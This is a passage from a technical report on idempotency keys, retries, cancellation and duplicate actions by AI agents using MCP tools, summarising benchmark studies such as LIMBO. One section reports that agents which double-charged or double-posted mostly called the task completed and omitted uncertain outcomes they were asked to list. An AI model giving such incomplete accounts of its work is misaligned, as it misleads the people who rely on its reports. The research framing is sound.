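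The shares of the small categories are uncertain. Seven gateways in a sample of 1,000 are consistent with a true share of about 0.3 to 1.4 percent, even if the model classified every repository correctly. Alexander gives no error rate for the classification. If the model misclassified 1 percent of the 900 repositories in the top row, that would be nine servers, more than the whole gateway category.

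The survey also counts every repository equally. Google's open-source MCP Toolbox for Databases, which handled over 20 million tool calls in a month according to the Agentic AI Foundation, would count as much as a student's project. The survey omits companies' private gateways and logging systems that operators configure outside the server's code. Alexander mentions elsewhere that some servers label traces and logs with the session identifier. These servers matter most for grouping calls, but the table has no category for them, and the survey doesn't estimate how many there are.

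Handles partly offset this loss. Model Context Protocol (2026), in the post on the release candidate, describes the model's ability to see handles as a gain, and Nwodo and Garg point out that auditors can see them too. If the agent charges the card in June and refunds it in August, the same payment identifier appears in both calls, so an auditor can match them even though no session would have lasted that long. But a handle identifies what the agent acted on, not the task it was working on. The lookup of customer C-482 and the receipt for order A-1001 have no handle in common, so an auditor can't match them this way.

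The maintainers have the better case when a public server takes calls from many different clients, because session lengths varied too much to support a safety rule or a dependable audit. But a company that ran its own host, gateway and servers had chosen the client and knew when its sessions began and ended, so it may have lost a sound record of each interaction. Such a company can also replace that record most easily, by having its host attach an order number to every call.

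The courier has to accept whatever other companies' hosts send. It could make an order reference a required argument of its booking tool, but the model would usually fill it in, and the courier could not check that the reference was correct.

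## How does an idempotency key make a repeated call safe?

A service can stop a repeated call from taking effect twice if it stores an identifier attached to the call, such as an order number. The identifier also helps an auditor group log entries.

Suppose the order desk's client asks the payment server to charge a card 120 dollars and gets no reply within 30 seconds. The network may have dropped the request, leaving the card uncharged. The server may have charged the card, but the network dropped the reply. Or the server may still be working and charge the card a minute from now, which is a late commit. The client can't tell these cases apart, so a timeout is an unknown rather than a failure, as Munjal puts it in *Why MCP actions aren't as safe as you think*.

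Suppose the shop takes 10,000 orders a day, one charge in a hundred times out, and half of those charges went through. If the shop retries all 100, 50 customers pay twice. If it abandons all 100, 50 customers have paid for lamps they won't get and the shop loses the other 50 sales. Munjal advises agents to look up the payment before acting again. This helps when the network dropped the reply, but a delayed charge can still commit after the lookup.

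At-most-once delivery means sending a message once and never repeating it, so it arrives once or not at all. At-least-once delivery means repeating the message until a reply comes back. No way of sending messages can guarantee exactly-once delivery, because the network can drop the last message of any exchange without its sender finding out. But the shop only needs the charge to happen exactly once, and it can have that if it keeps repeating the request and the service recognises the repeats.

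### The algorithm

An idempotency key is an identifier for one intended action, sent with every attempt at it. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Before the first attempt, the host chooses a key and saves it with the order.
2. The client sends the same key on every attempt.
3. The server looks for a stored record under that caller and key.
4. If there is a record, the server compares a hash (a short fingerprint) of the arguments with the stored one. If they match, it returns the stored result. If they differ, it rejects the call.
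5. If there is no record, the server performs the effect and stores the key, the hash and the result, all in one database transaction.
6. The server deletes the record after a published period.

Assume for now that the payment server stores payments in its own database. The host chooses the key `A-1001/charge/1`, and the first reply gets lost.

| Delivery | Stored under the key | What the server does | Total charged |
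|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02, first attempt | Nothing | Charges the card and stores payment `pay_77`, but the reply never arrives | 120 dollars |
| 14:03, retry | `pay_77`, same arguments | Returns `pay_77` | 120 dollars |
| 14:20, retry after the host crashes and restarts | `pay_77`, same arguments | Returns `pay_77` | 120 dollars |

If the network had dropped the first request instead of the first reply, the server would have found no record of the key at 14:03 and charged the card then. The host sends the same retry in both cases, so it doesn't have to determine which message was lost. It also gets the payment identifier, which it will need for a refund.

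The retry at 14:20 works only because the host saved the key before it sent anything. A random key would work just as well if the host saved it in time. But if the key is built from the order number, a host that has lost everything except the order can recreate it. The key's last digit lets the shop deliberately charge the same order again, for example after refunding the wrong card.

The lookup has to include the caller, because two shops may both choose the key `order-1001`, and the second shop would otherwise receive the first one's payment details. AdCP, the Ad Context Protocol for agents that buy and sell advertising, requires this. To compare arguments, its Python library puts each request into a standard form, where field order makes no difference and 120.0 becomes 120, and hashes the result.

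Standard form does not help if the model changes the wording. Suppose the charge includes a note to the customer. The model writes "One lamp" on the first attempt and "1 x lamp" on the second, so the hashes differ and the server rejects the retry. This prevents a second charge, but the host still cannot determine whether the first one succeeded. The host should save the arguments along with the key and resend them, rather than have the model write the request again.

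### Simultaneous requests and crashes

If a client gives up after 30 seconds and retries immediately, the server may well still be handling the first request. In AdCP's published code, the server looks up the key, runs the tool, and stores the result only after the tool finishes. If the retry arrives before then, the server finds no record and runs the tool a second time.

The remedy is to insert the key before doing the work, under a rule that the database accepts each key only once. King Yew C, responding to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, describes such a uniqueness constraint as part of the control for payments made by agents. In outline:

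```
charge_card(caller, key, order, amount):
    begin transaction
        try to insert (caller, key, hash of order and amount)
        if the key already exists:
            if the hashes differ: reject the call
            return the stored result
        record the charge
        store the result with the key
    commit
    return the result
```

If two requests with the same key arrive together, the database typically makes the second insert wait until the first transaction ends. If the first transaction commits, the second request gets the stored result. If it fails, the database removes the key and the second request makes the charge.

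The single transaction also handles crashes, because the database keeps both the charge and the key or neither of them. Without it, the server still has to choose between at-least-once and at-most-once execution. If it charges first and crashes before storing the key, the retry charges the customer again. If it stores the key first and crashes before charging, it treats the retry as a repeat although no money has moved.

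AdCP's library leaves some risk that a repeated call will take effect twice. If it can't store the result after the tool has run, it logs a warning and returns the result anyway. According to comments in the code, an error would look to the caller like a failed purchase and prompt a retry, which would buy the advertising again. The library also stores nothing if the tool itself ends in an error, so a retry runs the tool again. This is useful if the tool failed before doing anything, but a tool that charges the card and then fails while formatting the receipt will charge the card again. According to the documentation, a planned version for the Postgres database will commit the purchase and the key together.

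### How long a key lasts

Servers can't store keys forever, and a retry that arrives after the server has deleted the record counts as a new request. AdCP allows retention periods between one hour and seven days and recommends at least 24 hours. With a 24-hour period, a host that crashes on Friday evening and resumes on Monday morning could charge the customer twice, even if it resends the correct key.

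AdCP requires sellers to state the period in their list of capabilities, so a buyer's software can tell when a retry is no longer safe. After that, the shop has to search the processor's payments for order A-1001, and a person may have to decide what to do. The permanent record of payments should be kept elsewhere in any case. The Agentic AI Foundation says this about its reference design for an MCP server, whose stored replies expire and "are not a permanent business ledger".

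### When the service passes the work on

The real payment server doesn't hold the money. It calls the card processor, whose database is outside its transaction, so it can no longer commit the charge and the key together. It needs a second key for the processor:

1. The payment server stores the host's key, marks the charge as started, and saves the key it will use with the processor.
2. It calls the processor with that second key.
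3. It stores the processor's answer and marks the charge as finished.

If the server crashes after step 2, the next retry finds a charge that was started but not finished. The server repeats step 2 with the saved key, and the processor returns the original payment. This fails if the server generates a new key for each call to the processor, or if the processor deletes its keys sooner than the server does. It also fails if the last service in the chain doesn't accept keys. For example, a mail provider that ignores them may send the customer two confirmations, even if every earlier service handles keys correctly.

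Retries multiply when a call passes through several layers. Munjal counts five layers between a model and an effect, each of which may retry independently. If each layer makes up to three attempts per request, one instruction from the model can become 3⁵, or 243, calls to the final system. A shared idempotency key reduces 243 possible charges to one, but that system still has to handle every call. Munjal advises letting only one layer retry and having the others report failures upwards.

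### Calls that can do without a key

Some operations are idempotent by nature. If the stock server has a `set_quantity` tool, calling `set_quantity(7)` once or twice leaves seven lamps in stock. With `add(1)`, a stock of six becomes seven after one call and eight after two. Munjal therefore recommends tools that set a value over tools that change it by an amount.

Repeating a call that sets a value is safe only if nobody else changes the value between the two attempts. Suppose the agent sets the quantity to seven and the reply gets lost. A colleague then sells a lamp, reducing the count to six, and the agent's retry sets it back to seven. The shop now offers a lamp it doesn't have. Munjal's remedy is for the agent to send the version number it last read, and for the server to make the change only if the record still has that version number. The retry then fails, and the agent has to read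 the count again before it does anything else.

A repeated call can have side effects beyond the stored value that are easy to miss. In one of Munjal's examples, during an unreliable software deployment, an agent made the same call three times to a tool that creates or updates a support ticket. The ticket ended up correct, but the people following it got three emails, and the repeats twice reset the clock that measures how fast the company responds. A key would have prevented the extra emails and resets if the server sent emails and reset the clock only for calls it had not seen before.

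### Retries and cancellation in MCP

Every MCP request already has an identifier, the `id` field, which looks as if it could serve as a key. It can't, because Model Context Protocol's list of changes in the July revision requires a client whose response stream breaks to send the request again under a new ID. The two attempts at the lamp charge look like this, with most fields left out:

```
{"id": 7, "method": "tools/call", "params": {"name": "charge_card",
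  "arguments": {"order": "A-1001", "amount_usd": 120}}}

{"id": 8, "method": "tools/call", "params": {"name": "charge_card",
  "arguments": {"order": "A-1001", "amount_usd": 120}}}
```

The server can't tell from these messages whether the client is retrying a charge or asking to charge the same order twice. Even without the rule about new IDs, 7 would be a poor key, because the base rules of the Model Context Protocol only require an ID to differ from those of the sender's other unanswered requests. The client may therefore use 7 again for a different request once the first has been answered.

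Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) now also requires the server to treat a broken connection, which closes the response stream, as a cancellation. The server must then send nothing further about that request, but stopping work "as soon as practical" is only recommended. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) recommends that clients set a time limit on every request and cancel when it runs out, but notes that a cancellation may arrive after the server has finished. Cancelling a request to make a charge therefore doesn't refund a charge that has already gone through, and a host that logs the charge as "cancelled" may be wrong.

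The cancellation rule can cause the same problem as the crash described above. Suppose the client's network drops for a second just after the processor has taken the 120 dollars. If the server stops immediately, it never saves the result, so the card has been charged but the server has no record of the payment. The developer can avoid this by having the server ignore cancellation from the time it calls the processor until it has saved the result. The specification permits this because servers may ignore the cancellation of a request that they cannot cancel.

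Local servers share a single message channel with the client, so the client cancels a call by sending a notification. The server's reply may already be on its way, and the Model Context Protocol advises clients to ignore replies that arrive after cancellation. In the lamp example, that reply could be the only notice the shop gets that the charge went through, so the host would do well to log it even if the client discards it.

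None of these rules prevents a second charge. The US National Security Agency said in May 2026 that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP", as quoted in TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask*.

### A label for tools that are safe to repeat

An MCP server can use the `idempotentHint` label to describe a tool as safe to repeat. According to the Model Context Protocol's C# documentation, the label indicates that repeated calls with the same arguments have no additional effect. A host could use it to decide whether to retry without asking anyone.

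Labelling a tool idempotent does not make it so, and the protocol does not check that the label is accurate. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat such labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Munjal gives the example of a refund tool that is labelled idempotent but pays out again on every call. Its developer may have applied the label in good faith, assuming that the payment company filters out duplicates.

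Even an accurate idempotency label is limited because it is defined by a call's arguments, not the caller's intentions. If a customer buys two identical lamps in separate purchases, and the charging tool takes only a card and an amount, both calls have the same arguments. A tool that had no additional effect the second time would not charge for the second lamp. Adding a key as an argument solves this. A retry reuses the original key and a new purchase gets a new one, so the tool can charge for both lamps and still match its label.

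### The proposal for a key in every call

In March 2026, *wip* ("work in progress"; MarlzRana, 2026) proposed adding a standard field for the idempotency key to MCP's Python SDK. The client would create a key for each tool call, and a setting would let it retry with the same key after a timeout.

The accompanying *MCP Idempotency Demo* sets up a payment tool and an account with 100 euros. The client requests a payment of 25 euros and waits two seconds for a reply. The server makes the payment, stores the key and pauses for five seconds, so the client times out and retries. The server finds the key and replies that it has already processed the payment. The account ends with 75 euros and one transaction.

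The demonstration handles little beyond a lost reply. The server holds its accounts and keys in memory, so a restart erases both, and the code does not compare arguments when a key is reused. The code also labels the payment tool idempotent, which is inaccurate under the definition above because the key travels outside the arguments. Two calls with the same arguments and different keys would take 50 euros.

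A more serious limitation is that the kit creates a new key each time a program calls its `call_tool` function, so the key covers only the kit's own retries. If those also time out, the host passes an error to the model, which may well request the payment again. The kit would treat that request as a new call with a new key, and the server would pay twice. To cover the model's retries as well, the host has to tie the key to the order.

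A maintainer closed the proposal the same day because the kit can't introduce fields that the specification doesn't have. According to the comment on MarlzRana's proposal, the maintainers had put off idempotency keys while designing tasks in 2025. They had assigned them to the group responsible for transports, which govern how MCP messages travel, but nobody had yet filed a formal proposal.

Keys have made little visible progress since. Model Context Protocol's index of late November 2026 lists no accepted or final proposals on them, although it omits open drafts, and the November roadmap does not include them among its planned deliverables. It is also unclear which group would take them on. Model Context Protocol's charter for the transports group includes delivery guarantees but excludes the behaviour of tools and tasks, and a key that stops a tool from charging twice involves both delivery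 and tool behaviour. The idea came out of discussions among financial firms, whose group can't sponsor a proposal by itself under its present charter from Model Context Protocol. The review window for the release planned for 30 March 2027 closes two and a half months earlier, around mid-January, according to Model Context Protocol, so a standard key in that release looks unlikely.

### Keys in other protocols

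A server's developer can add an idempotency key to any tool as an ordinary argument, without waiting for a standard field. AdCP works this way, including when it runs over MCP.

| | MCP, July 2026 | The closed Python proposal | AdCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the key travels | No standard place | A field next to the arguments | Among the arguments |
| Call without a key | Normal | The sample tool refuses it | The server must reject it |
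| Same key, different arguments | No rule | The sample tool ignores the difference | Conflict error |
| How long keys last | No rule | Until the sample server restarts | One hour to seven days, announced by the seller |

AdCP's library doesn't enforce everything AdCP's rules require. If the server's developer forgets to connect the login system, the library can't identify the caller, so it runs every purchase without checking for repeats. It warns the developer only once.

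When an idempotency key is passed as an ordinary tool argument, the host of a general-purpose agent has no standard way to recognize it. By default, the model fills in the key and may write a different one when it retries the call. A team that knows its tools can have its host overwrite the model's value. A standard field would let any host set the key for any tool, which is the best argument for putting the key in the protocol.

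*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a proposed standard for ordinary web services, puts the key in a request header. The draft went to an IETF working group and credits patterns already in use at PayPal and Stripe, according to King Yew C. MCP's remote servers use HTTP, so a client and server could agree to use the header, but local servers have no HTTP headers. The July revision has a similar feature that lets a server mark an argument, which clients connecting over HTTP must then copy into a header. If the payment server marks its key this way, a gateway can spot repeated charges without reading the body of each request.

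The payment server could instead use a handle and split the charge into two tools. `create_charge` stores the order and amount, returns a handle and moves no money, and `confirm_charge` takes the handle and makes the charge. If the reply to `create_charge` is lost, the client calls the tool again, which leaves an unused draft on the server. If the reply to `confirm_charge` is lost, the client repeats the call with the same handle, and the server can detect that it has already made that charge. The model only has to copy an identifier it is given, which is easier than making one up and using it consistently. The server still has to deal with simultaneous requests and crashes, as it would with a key.

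### Tasks and the lost first reply

Under the Model Context Protocol's proposal for removing the handshake, any work that must survive a broken connection uses the Tasks extension. The server decides whether a call becomes a task. The client can declare support for tasks but can't request one.

Once the client has the identifier, it can repeat every later request safely. The `tasks/get` request only reads the task's status. In an earlier draft, it could also carry the user's answers to the server's questions, but Chang and McCaffrey moved those into a separate `tasks/update` request, partly because a repeated `tasks/get` could have submitted the answers again. Each question has an identifier that the server may not reuse within the task, and the server should ignore an answer to a question it has already settled. The question's identifier therefore works as an idempotency key, but only for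 the answers.

The call that starts the task has no such protection. Because the server must store the task before it replies, a lost reply still leaves the shop with a booking it can't find. TinyFish's *MCP's new tasks primitive formalizes the handoff problem* raised this objection to the experimental version of tasks. The redesign did not fix the problem, because the server still creates the identifier. Tasks do make it rarer. If the depot takes ten minutes to confirm a van, a broken connection at any time in those ten minutes can lose the reply to an ordinary call, but a task is at risk only until the identifier arrives, perhaps a second.

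The client can also lose track of a task later. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* lets servers delete a task once its stated lifetime ends. Servers that keep tasks in memory lose them in a crash, as Model Context Protocol's C# documentation warns about the kit's simple task store. In either case, the client gets an error saying that the task doesn't exist and can't tell from it whether the courier booked the van.

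The courier's booking tool can accept a key and store the task identifier as the result for that key. If the shop never receives the first reply, it repeats the call with the same key and gets the identifier of the booking already in progress. The courier also has to store the final outcome under the key, or a shop that retries after the task has expired will get an identifier that no longer works.

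## How often do agents duplicate actions, and what prevents it?

An idempotency key prevents a second charge only if the service accepts keys and the caller sends the same one on every attempt. If a service accepts no keys, an agent can at best check the outcome of its earlier attempt before retrying. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how well agents manage this by running them 25,930 times in a simulated company called LIMBO and counting their actions.

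### The LIMBO experiment

LIMBO has six simulated services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. In each run, or episode, an agent gets a task built from one of twelve templates, such as charging two or three customers for an invoice and emailing the finance team. Every instruction ends with a request that each action happen exactly once. The agent can also wait on a simulated clock or ask a simulated human operator for help.

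In most episodes, LIMBO interferes with one write, meaning a call that changes something. It has twelve faults:

- Four faults look like a timeout. The service may never have acted, may have acted and lost the reply, may act 90 seconds after the request, or may act after a random delay of 40 seconds to two hours.
- Two faults return a server error, which is accurate in one case and misleading in the other because the service did act.
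- One fault stops a batch of changes halfway.
- One fault, redelivery, has the network deliver a request twice while the agent sees a normal success.
- Four faults are plain failures: a brief interruption, a rate limit, a lasting outage and a renamed input field.

LIMBO records every effect in a ledger, and a program grades the agent from that ledger instead of from what the agent reports. If the agent charges a customer twice and then refunds one charge, the program still counts the episode as a duplicate.

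Li tested nine models from five companies in a simple loop, and tested some of them in three production harnesses as well (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI). A harness is the software that runs the model and passes on its tool calls, roughly a host in MCP terms. Only two of the eleven kinds of write that are unsafe to repeat accept a key in the standard version of LIMBO, while all eleven do in a second version.

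### Why checking first can't guarantee a single effect

Suppose a payment server doesn't accept idempotency keys, and a request to charge 120 dollars times out. The network may have dropped the request, in which case the charge will never happen, or the request may be stuck in a queue and take effect later. Li calls these cases observation-equivalent because the client gets the same timeout in both, and every lookup returns the same answer until the late charge becomes visible. Until then, the agent can't tell which case it is in.

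Li uses this to prove that checking alone cannot guarantee exactly one charge:

1. Take any recovery method that relies only on what the agent observes and always completes the order in world A within, say, ten minutes.
2. In world A, the card gets charged only if the agent sends the request again. The method must therefore resend it within ten minutes.
3. Suppose the original request in world B takes effect after an hour. For the first ten minutes, every lookup in B gives the same answer as in A.
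4. The method therefore resends the request in B as well, and the server charges the card.
5. After an hour, the original request charges the card again.

Replacing ten minutes with a day doesn't help, because the original request could take two days. The agent can avoid the risk only by leaving some orders in world A unfinished, for example by handing them to a person.

The argument doesn't apply if the delay has a known maximum. If the processor guarantees that a request takes effect within two minutes or not at all, and its list of payments is at most three minutes out of date, the client can wait five minutes after sending, check the list once, and safely retry if the payment isn't there. Li says few services publish such a limit. In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat the limit as something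 the provider has to supply, and note that a limit for the first request doesn't automatically cover later attempts.

### When a stable key is enough

Li also shows that a client gets exactly one effect if it keeps sending the request with the same key until it receives a reply. Every copy of the request carries that key, including a delayed original and any network duplicate, so at most one copy takes effect. Resending until a reply arrives ensures that at least one does.

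This requires the service to act on each key at most once, return the original result for repeated requests, and resume an interrupted batch where it stopped. The first attempt must carry the key, because a key added on the retry cannot identify the original request. An expired key is not grounds for a retry, according to Zhu and colleagues.

The service also has to reserve the key as soon as it accepts the first request. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (Retinraj, 2026) simulates a service that checks only for finished requests. In that service, a retry can finish before a delayed original, and the customer pays twice even though both requests use the same key.

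*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) concludes from such cases that a retry is justified if the provider guarantees that the same key will not cause a second effect, or if the agent has proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and cannot take effect later. A lookup that finds nothing usually doesn't prove this.

### Results by fault

Li classifies six of the nine models as frontier, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and two as weaker. The ninth, GPT-4.1, completed only part of the tests. The table shows the share of episodes with a duplicate.

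| Fault | What the agent sees | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| Misleading error | Server error | 8% | 47% |
| Late commit after 90 seconds | Timeout | 56% | 70% and 71% |
| Redelivery | Success | 74% | 75% each |

Frontier models almost always handle a lost acknowledgement correctly because they check whether the action took effect before retrying. When the service had never acted, agents still completed the task in 99 percent of episodes, so they were not simply avoiding retries.

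Checking whether an action took effect before retrying it gives the wrong answer when the original request is still pending. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a LinkedIn post and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find the new one, published it again, and reported the task as completed. The original post then appeared as well.

All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating a late write caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using lookups that lag behind events, and they waited for the length of the documented lag, counted from the error. For example, if an email request times out after 30 seconds and the Sent folder runs two minutes behind, an agent that waits two minutes checks at second 150 and sees only messages sent before second 30. If the original email goes out at second 90, it doesn't appear in the folder until second 210.

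Such a lookup can lead to more duplicates than having none. Frontier models duplicated 28 to 31 percent of unprotected writes when they could look them up, but only 13 percent when they couldn't, because then they usually asked the operator. This comparison rests on a single simulated social platform and an operator who always knew whether the write had gone through. A shop employee would often have to phone the card processor to find out.

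The redelivery figures are a poor measure of the agents, because an agent that sees a success has no reason to do anything more. The best and worst of these eight models therefore score almost the same. The 74 percent mainly reflects how many of LIMBO's writes have no protection against repetition.

Li also estimated how much of the explained variation in duplicates came from each factor. For faults that a lookup can settle, the choice of model accounted for 53 percent. For late commits and redelivery, the model accounted for 8 percent and the tool's contract, such as whether it accepts a key, accounted for 81 percent. Li added this breakdown after planning the study, so it is exploratory, but it is consistent with the proof.

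### What keys change

Four of the models also ran in the version of LIMBO where every unsafe write accepts a key. Without being told to, they attached a key in 98 percent of episodes with a fault. The overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent.

| Fault | Few writes accept keys | Every unsafe write accepts keys | Every unsafe write accepts keys, and added software attaches them |
|---|---|---|---|
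| Lost acknowledgement | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Misleading error | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Late commit | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| Batch stopped halfway | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 7% | 0% |

Idempotency keys prevent few duplicates when most services ignore them. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on 12 workflows in which the service acted but its reply was lost. Plain retries caused duplicates in 53 percent of trials. With keys, the three workflows whose services checked them had no duplicates, but the overall rate fell only to 45 percent because the other nine used services that ignored them.

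Wrapping the tools in software that checks before each retry mainly helps agents that don't check for themselves. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested this on one Google model in 300 simulated runs. At the highest fault rate, duplicates fell from 72 to 20 percent in a task that included a welcome message, and from 76 to 20 percent in an invoicing task. Each figure comes from only 25 runs, though, and the prompt for the unwrapped agent told it to retry without checking. In Li's test, Claude Opus 5.5 completed the task without duplicates in 77 percent of episodes with or without a similar wrapper, because it was already checking.

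### The cost of waiting instead

A shop whose processor doesn't accept keys could have its software hold every retry for a fixed time, then check whether the original request took effect. Li tested this with the same four models. When late requests always took effect after 90 seconds, holding retries for two minutes raised exactly-once success from 39 to 99 percent and added less than a minute to the average episode. Holding retries worked slightly better than keys, which some agents failed to send.

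It worked much less well with random delays of up to two hours:

| Method, with random delays | Exactly-once success | Average time per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No added waiting | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Hold retries for 5 minutes | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Hold retries for 15 minutes | 71% | 14.3 minutes |
| Hold retries for 1 hour | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every unsafe write, no added waiting | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

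Even an hour was too short for 18 percent of the delays. Li chose the range of delays, so these success rates wouldn't carry over to a real processor. Comparing the two experiments is more useful for a shop, because it shows that waiting is a good remedy when the provider publishes a short limit but a poor one when the shop has to guess the limit.

### Hosts and hidden retries

The harness made little difference. Agents caused duplicates in 27 percent of episodes in Copilot CLI, 29 percent in Hermes, 30 percent in Codex CLI and 26 percent in Li's simple loop. The rates were similar partly because Li gave all the harnesses the same opening instructions and restricted them to LIMBO's tools where possible.

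A host that retries failed requests on its own can duplicate actions. When Li added a layer that silently retried them up to three times, as many standard software kits do, exactly-once success fell from 72 to 50 percent. The layer turned every lost acknowledgement into a duplicate before the model could check whether the first request had succeeded.

A safety layer can also make a model less careful. One version told the model that the layer would verify the outcome before allowing an identical retry. GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator for help in only 3 percent of late-commit episodes, down from 12 percent, and its duplicate rate in those episodes rose from 50 to 71 percent. The layer's check was no better than the model at detecting requests still in transit. Li suggests that hosts attach keys silently, or tell the model that an outcome is unknown without promising to resolve it.

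### What agents report afterwards

In the main experiment, agents duplicated at least one action in 1,279 episodes. In 90 percent of these episodes, the agent reported the task as completed. In 80 percent, it also listed no actions whose outcomes it was unsure of, although it was asked to list them in the reporting tool.

Some of these agents could not have known about the double charge. After a redelivery, the agent has seen only one request and one success, so "completed" is an honest report. After a timeout, though, it has a reason to mention some doubt. Both reports mislead the employees who read them, so a shop that wants to find double charges has to compare the agent's record with the processor's list of payments.

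### How far the numbers carry

All these rates apply to episodes with an injected fault, not to an agent's ordinary work. In the earlier example of a shop with 10,000 orders a day, 100 charges time out and 50 of those go through. Suppose 45 of the 50 only lost their replies and five were late commits. At LIMBO's average rates for frontier models, lost replies would cause one double charge every four or five days, while late commits would cause nearly three a day. Li did not measure how common each fault is in real services, so nobody can work out a shop's actual rate from LIMBO alone.

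The services are simulations too. Their rules follow documented conventions, such as the card processor Stripe's treatment of idempotency keys, but Li chose the mix of protected and unprotected tools. A company whose tools mostly accept keys should expect a duplicate rate far below the overall rates.

The results are less precise than the number of episodes suggests, because the episodes come from only twelve templates and those built from the same template tend to turn out alike. After allowing for this, Li estimates GPT-6 Astra's duplicate rate under late commits at 13 to 42 percent and Claude Opus 5.5's at 51 to 82 percent. Those ranges don't overlap, but most other models' ranges do, so LIMBO gives only a rough ranking.

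Asking agents to act exactly once also reduced duplicates. Li repeated some of the tasks on six models without the sentence that made this request. The duplicate rate rose from 12 to 22 percent for faults that a lookup can settle, and from 58 to 71 percent for late commits. Most users don't add such a sentence, so their agents may duplicate more actions than the main results suggest.

But such an instruction can backfire. Retinraj tested how two OpenAI models recovered from a timeout in a task that asked for exactly one invoice, ticket or payment. When the service had never acted, the models completed the task in only 39 of 576 episodes and usually left the work undone. They completed all 576 after Retinraj explained that "exactly one" referred to the final effect rather than the number of attempts, and added a recovery procedure. In a follow-up with 288 episodes, the explanation alone was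 enough in 276. LIMBO's agents rarely made this mistake, so the exact wording evidently matters.

### Models as keepers of keys

A model usually keeps track of a key while its conversation is intact. In the LIMBO version with keys on every unsafe write, agents repeated a late write 490 times. They reused the original key in 432 cases, none of which caused a duplicate. In 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68 percent of these led to a duplicate. In the other two, the agent changed the key, for example by adding "retry1" to the end, and both caused a duplicate.

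An unrelated key in the conversation can make some models less likely to reuse the correct one. Liu and colleagues told models that repeating a request with its original key was safe, then mentioned a second, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in only 10 of 40 decisions when they called the invalid one a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when they called it an "Alternative key string". Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. The test covered only four software tasks, but an agent could easily find another order's key in a log.

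A restart is a bigger problem. Many hosts save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state, and return to one after a crash. Any key the model generated after that checkpoint is lost. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent transfer money through a simulated bank that recognised repeats by a reference number the agent generated. When the host restored a checkpoint from before the transfer, the agent generated a new number and the bank made a second transfer. This happened in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 without one.

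Ten runs with one model are a small sample, but the setup made the result almost inevitable, since a new random number will almost never match the old one. A model that builds its keys from the task might do better. In one LIMBO episode, Claude Opus 5.5 used the key `lumen-7.11.2-announce-mastodon` for an announcement. After a restart it could well write the same key again, but if it left out "announce", the service would treat the request as new.

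Zheng and colleagues also collected problem reports from the users and developers of 12 agent frameworks. For ten of them, the main finding is repeated actions: LangGraph runs tools again when it resumes a workflow, CrewAI resends emails, and retries in n8n charge customers twice. For the other two, Google ADK and Cursor, the main finding is that their undo functions are limited. None of the 12 enforces exactly-once tool calls. The survey relies largely on bug reports and forum posts, usually one to eight per framework, so it shows that the problem is widespread but not how often it occurs.

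### Three ways to relieve the model of the job

To prevent duplicate actions, the host can set the idempotency key itself, store each result and return it when the agent repeats the step, or have a second model judge whether a new call repeats an old one. Each method can still miss a duplicate or block an action the user wants.

| Remedy | A duplicate gets through if | A wanted action doesn't happen if |
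|---|---|---|
| The host fixes the key | The service ignores keys, or the retry gets a different key | Two separate actions get the same key |
| The host returns a stored result | The host crashes after the effect but before it saves the result | The host returns an old result for a new action |
| A second model compares intentions | It judges a repeat to be new, or the log has no entry for the first call | It judges a new action to be a repeat |

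How well a fixed key works depends on what the host builds it from. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends hashing the workflow identifier, task type and request body, and warns against random identifiers and timestamps generated at retry time. Including the request body is a weakness for agents because if the model rewords the note to the customer after a restart, the key changes and the customer pays twice.

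The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) instead computes the key from selected input fields, so a developer could include the order number and leave out the note. But with too few fields, a new purchase can be treated as a retry. If the key covers only the customer and the amount, a second lamp bought the same day gets the stored result of the first purchase, because the tool stores keys for 24 hours by default. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues add the current time period to the key, which lets the customer buy again in a later period, but a retry just after the period ends also gets a new key.

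A key made from the order number and the step, such as `A-1001/charge/1`, avoids these errors as long as the host can tell which step a call belongs to. A restarted model may change its plan, for example by splitting the 120 dollars into two charges of 60. If the host gives the first charge the original key, the service rejects it because the amount differs, so the customer doesn't pay twice, but a person has to sort out the order.

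The host can return a stored result without the service's help. After a restart, it finds the saved payment identifier and gives it to the model without calling the payment server. But no transaction covers both a program and a remote service, according to lecture slides from UT Austin. If the host crashes after the charge but before saving the result, it has the same choice the payment server had, between risking a second charge and risking none. An AWS kit that resumes interrupted workflows reruns such a step by default. Its other setting reports an error instead, although a separate retry rule can still rerun the step.

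Zheng and colleagues propose that the host log every call it can't reverse and that, after a restore, a second model compare each new call with the log. The model would look at the amount and the recipient and ignore details that vary by chance, such as reference numbers. If the two calls meant the same thing, the agent would get the stored result. If they differed, the host would block the new call until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task. This could catch a duplicate call with a reworded note, which a hash comparison would miss. But Zheng and colleagues have not built or tested it, and they expect the second model to make some mistakes.

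For payments, a key fixed by the host is the best of the three remedies if the processor accepts one, because only the key still works when the host crashes before saving the result. For a service without keys, a saved result prevents duplicates after most restarts. If the host has no result for a call it knows it sent, it should not let the agent send the call again until the service or a person has confirmed that the first attempt failed permanently.

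## How does a saga undo steps that have already taken effect?

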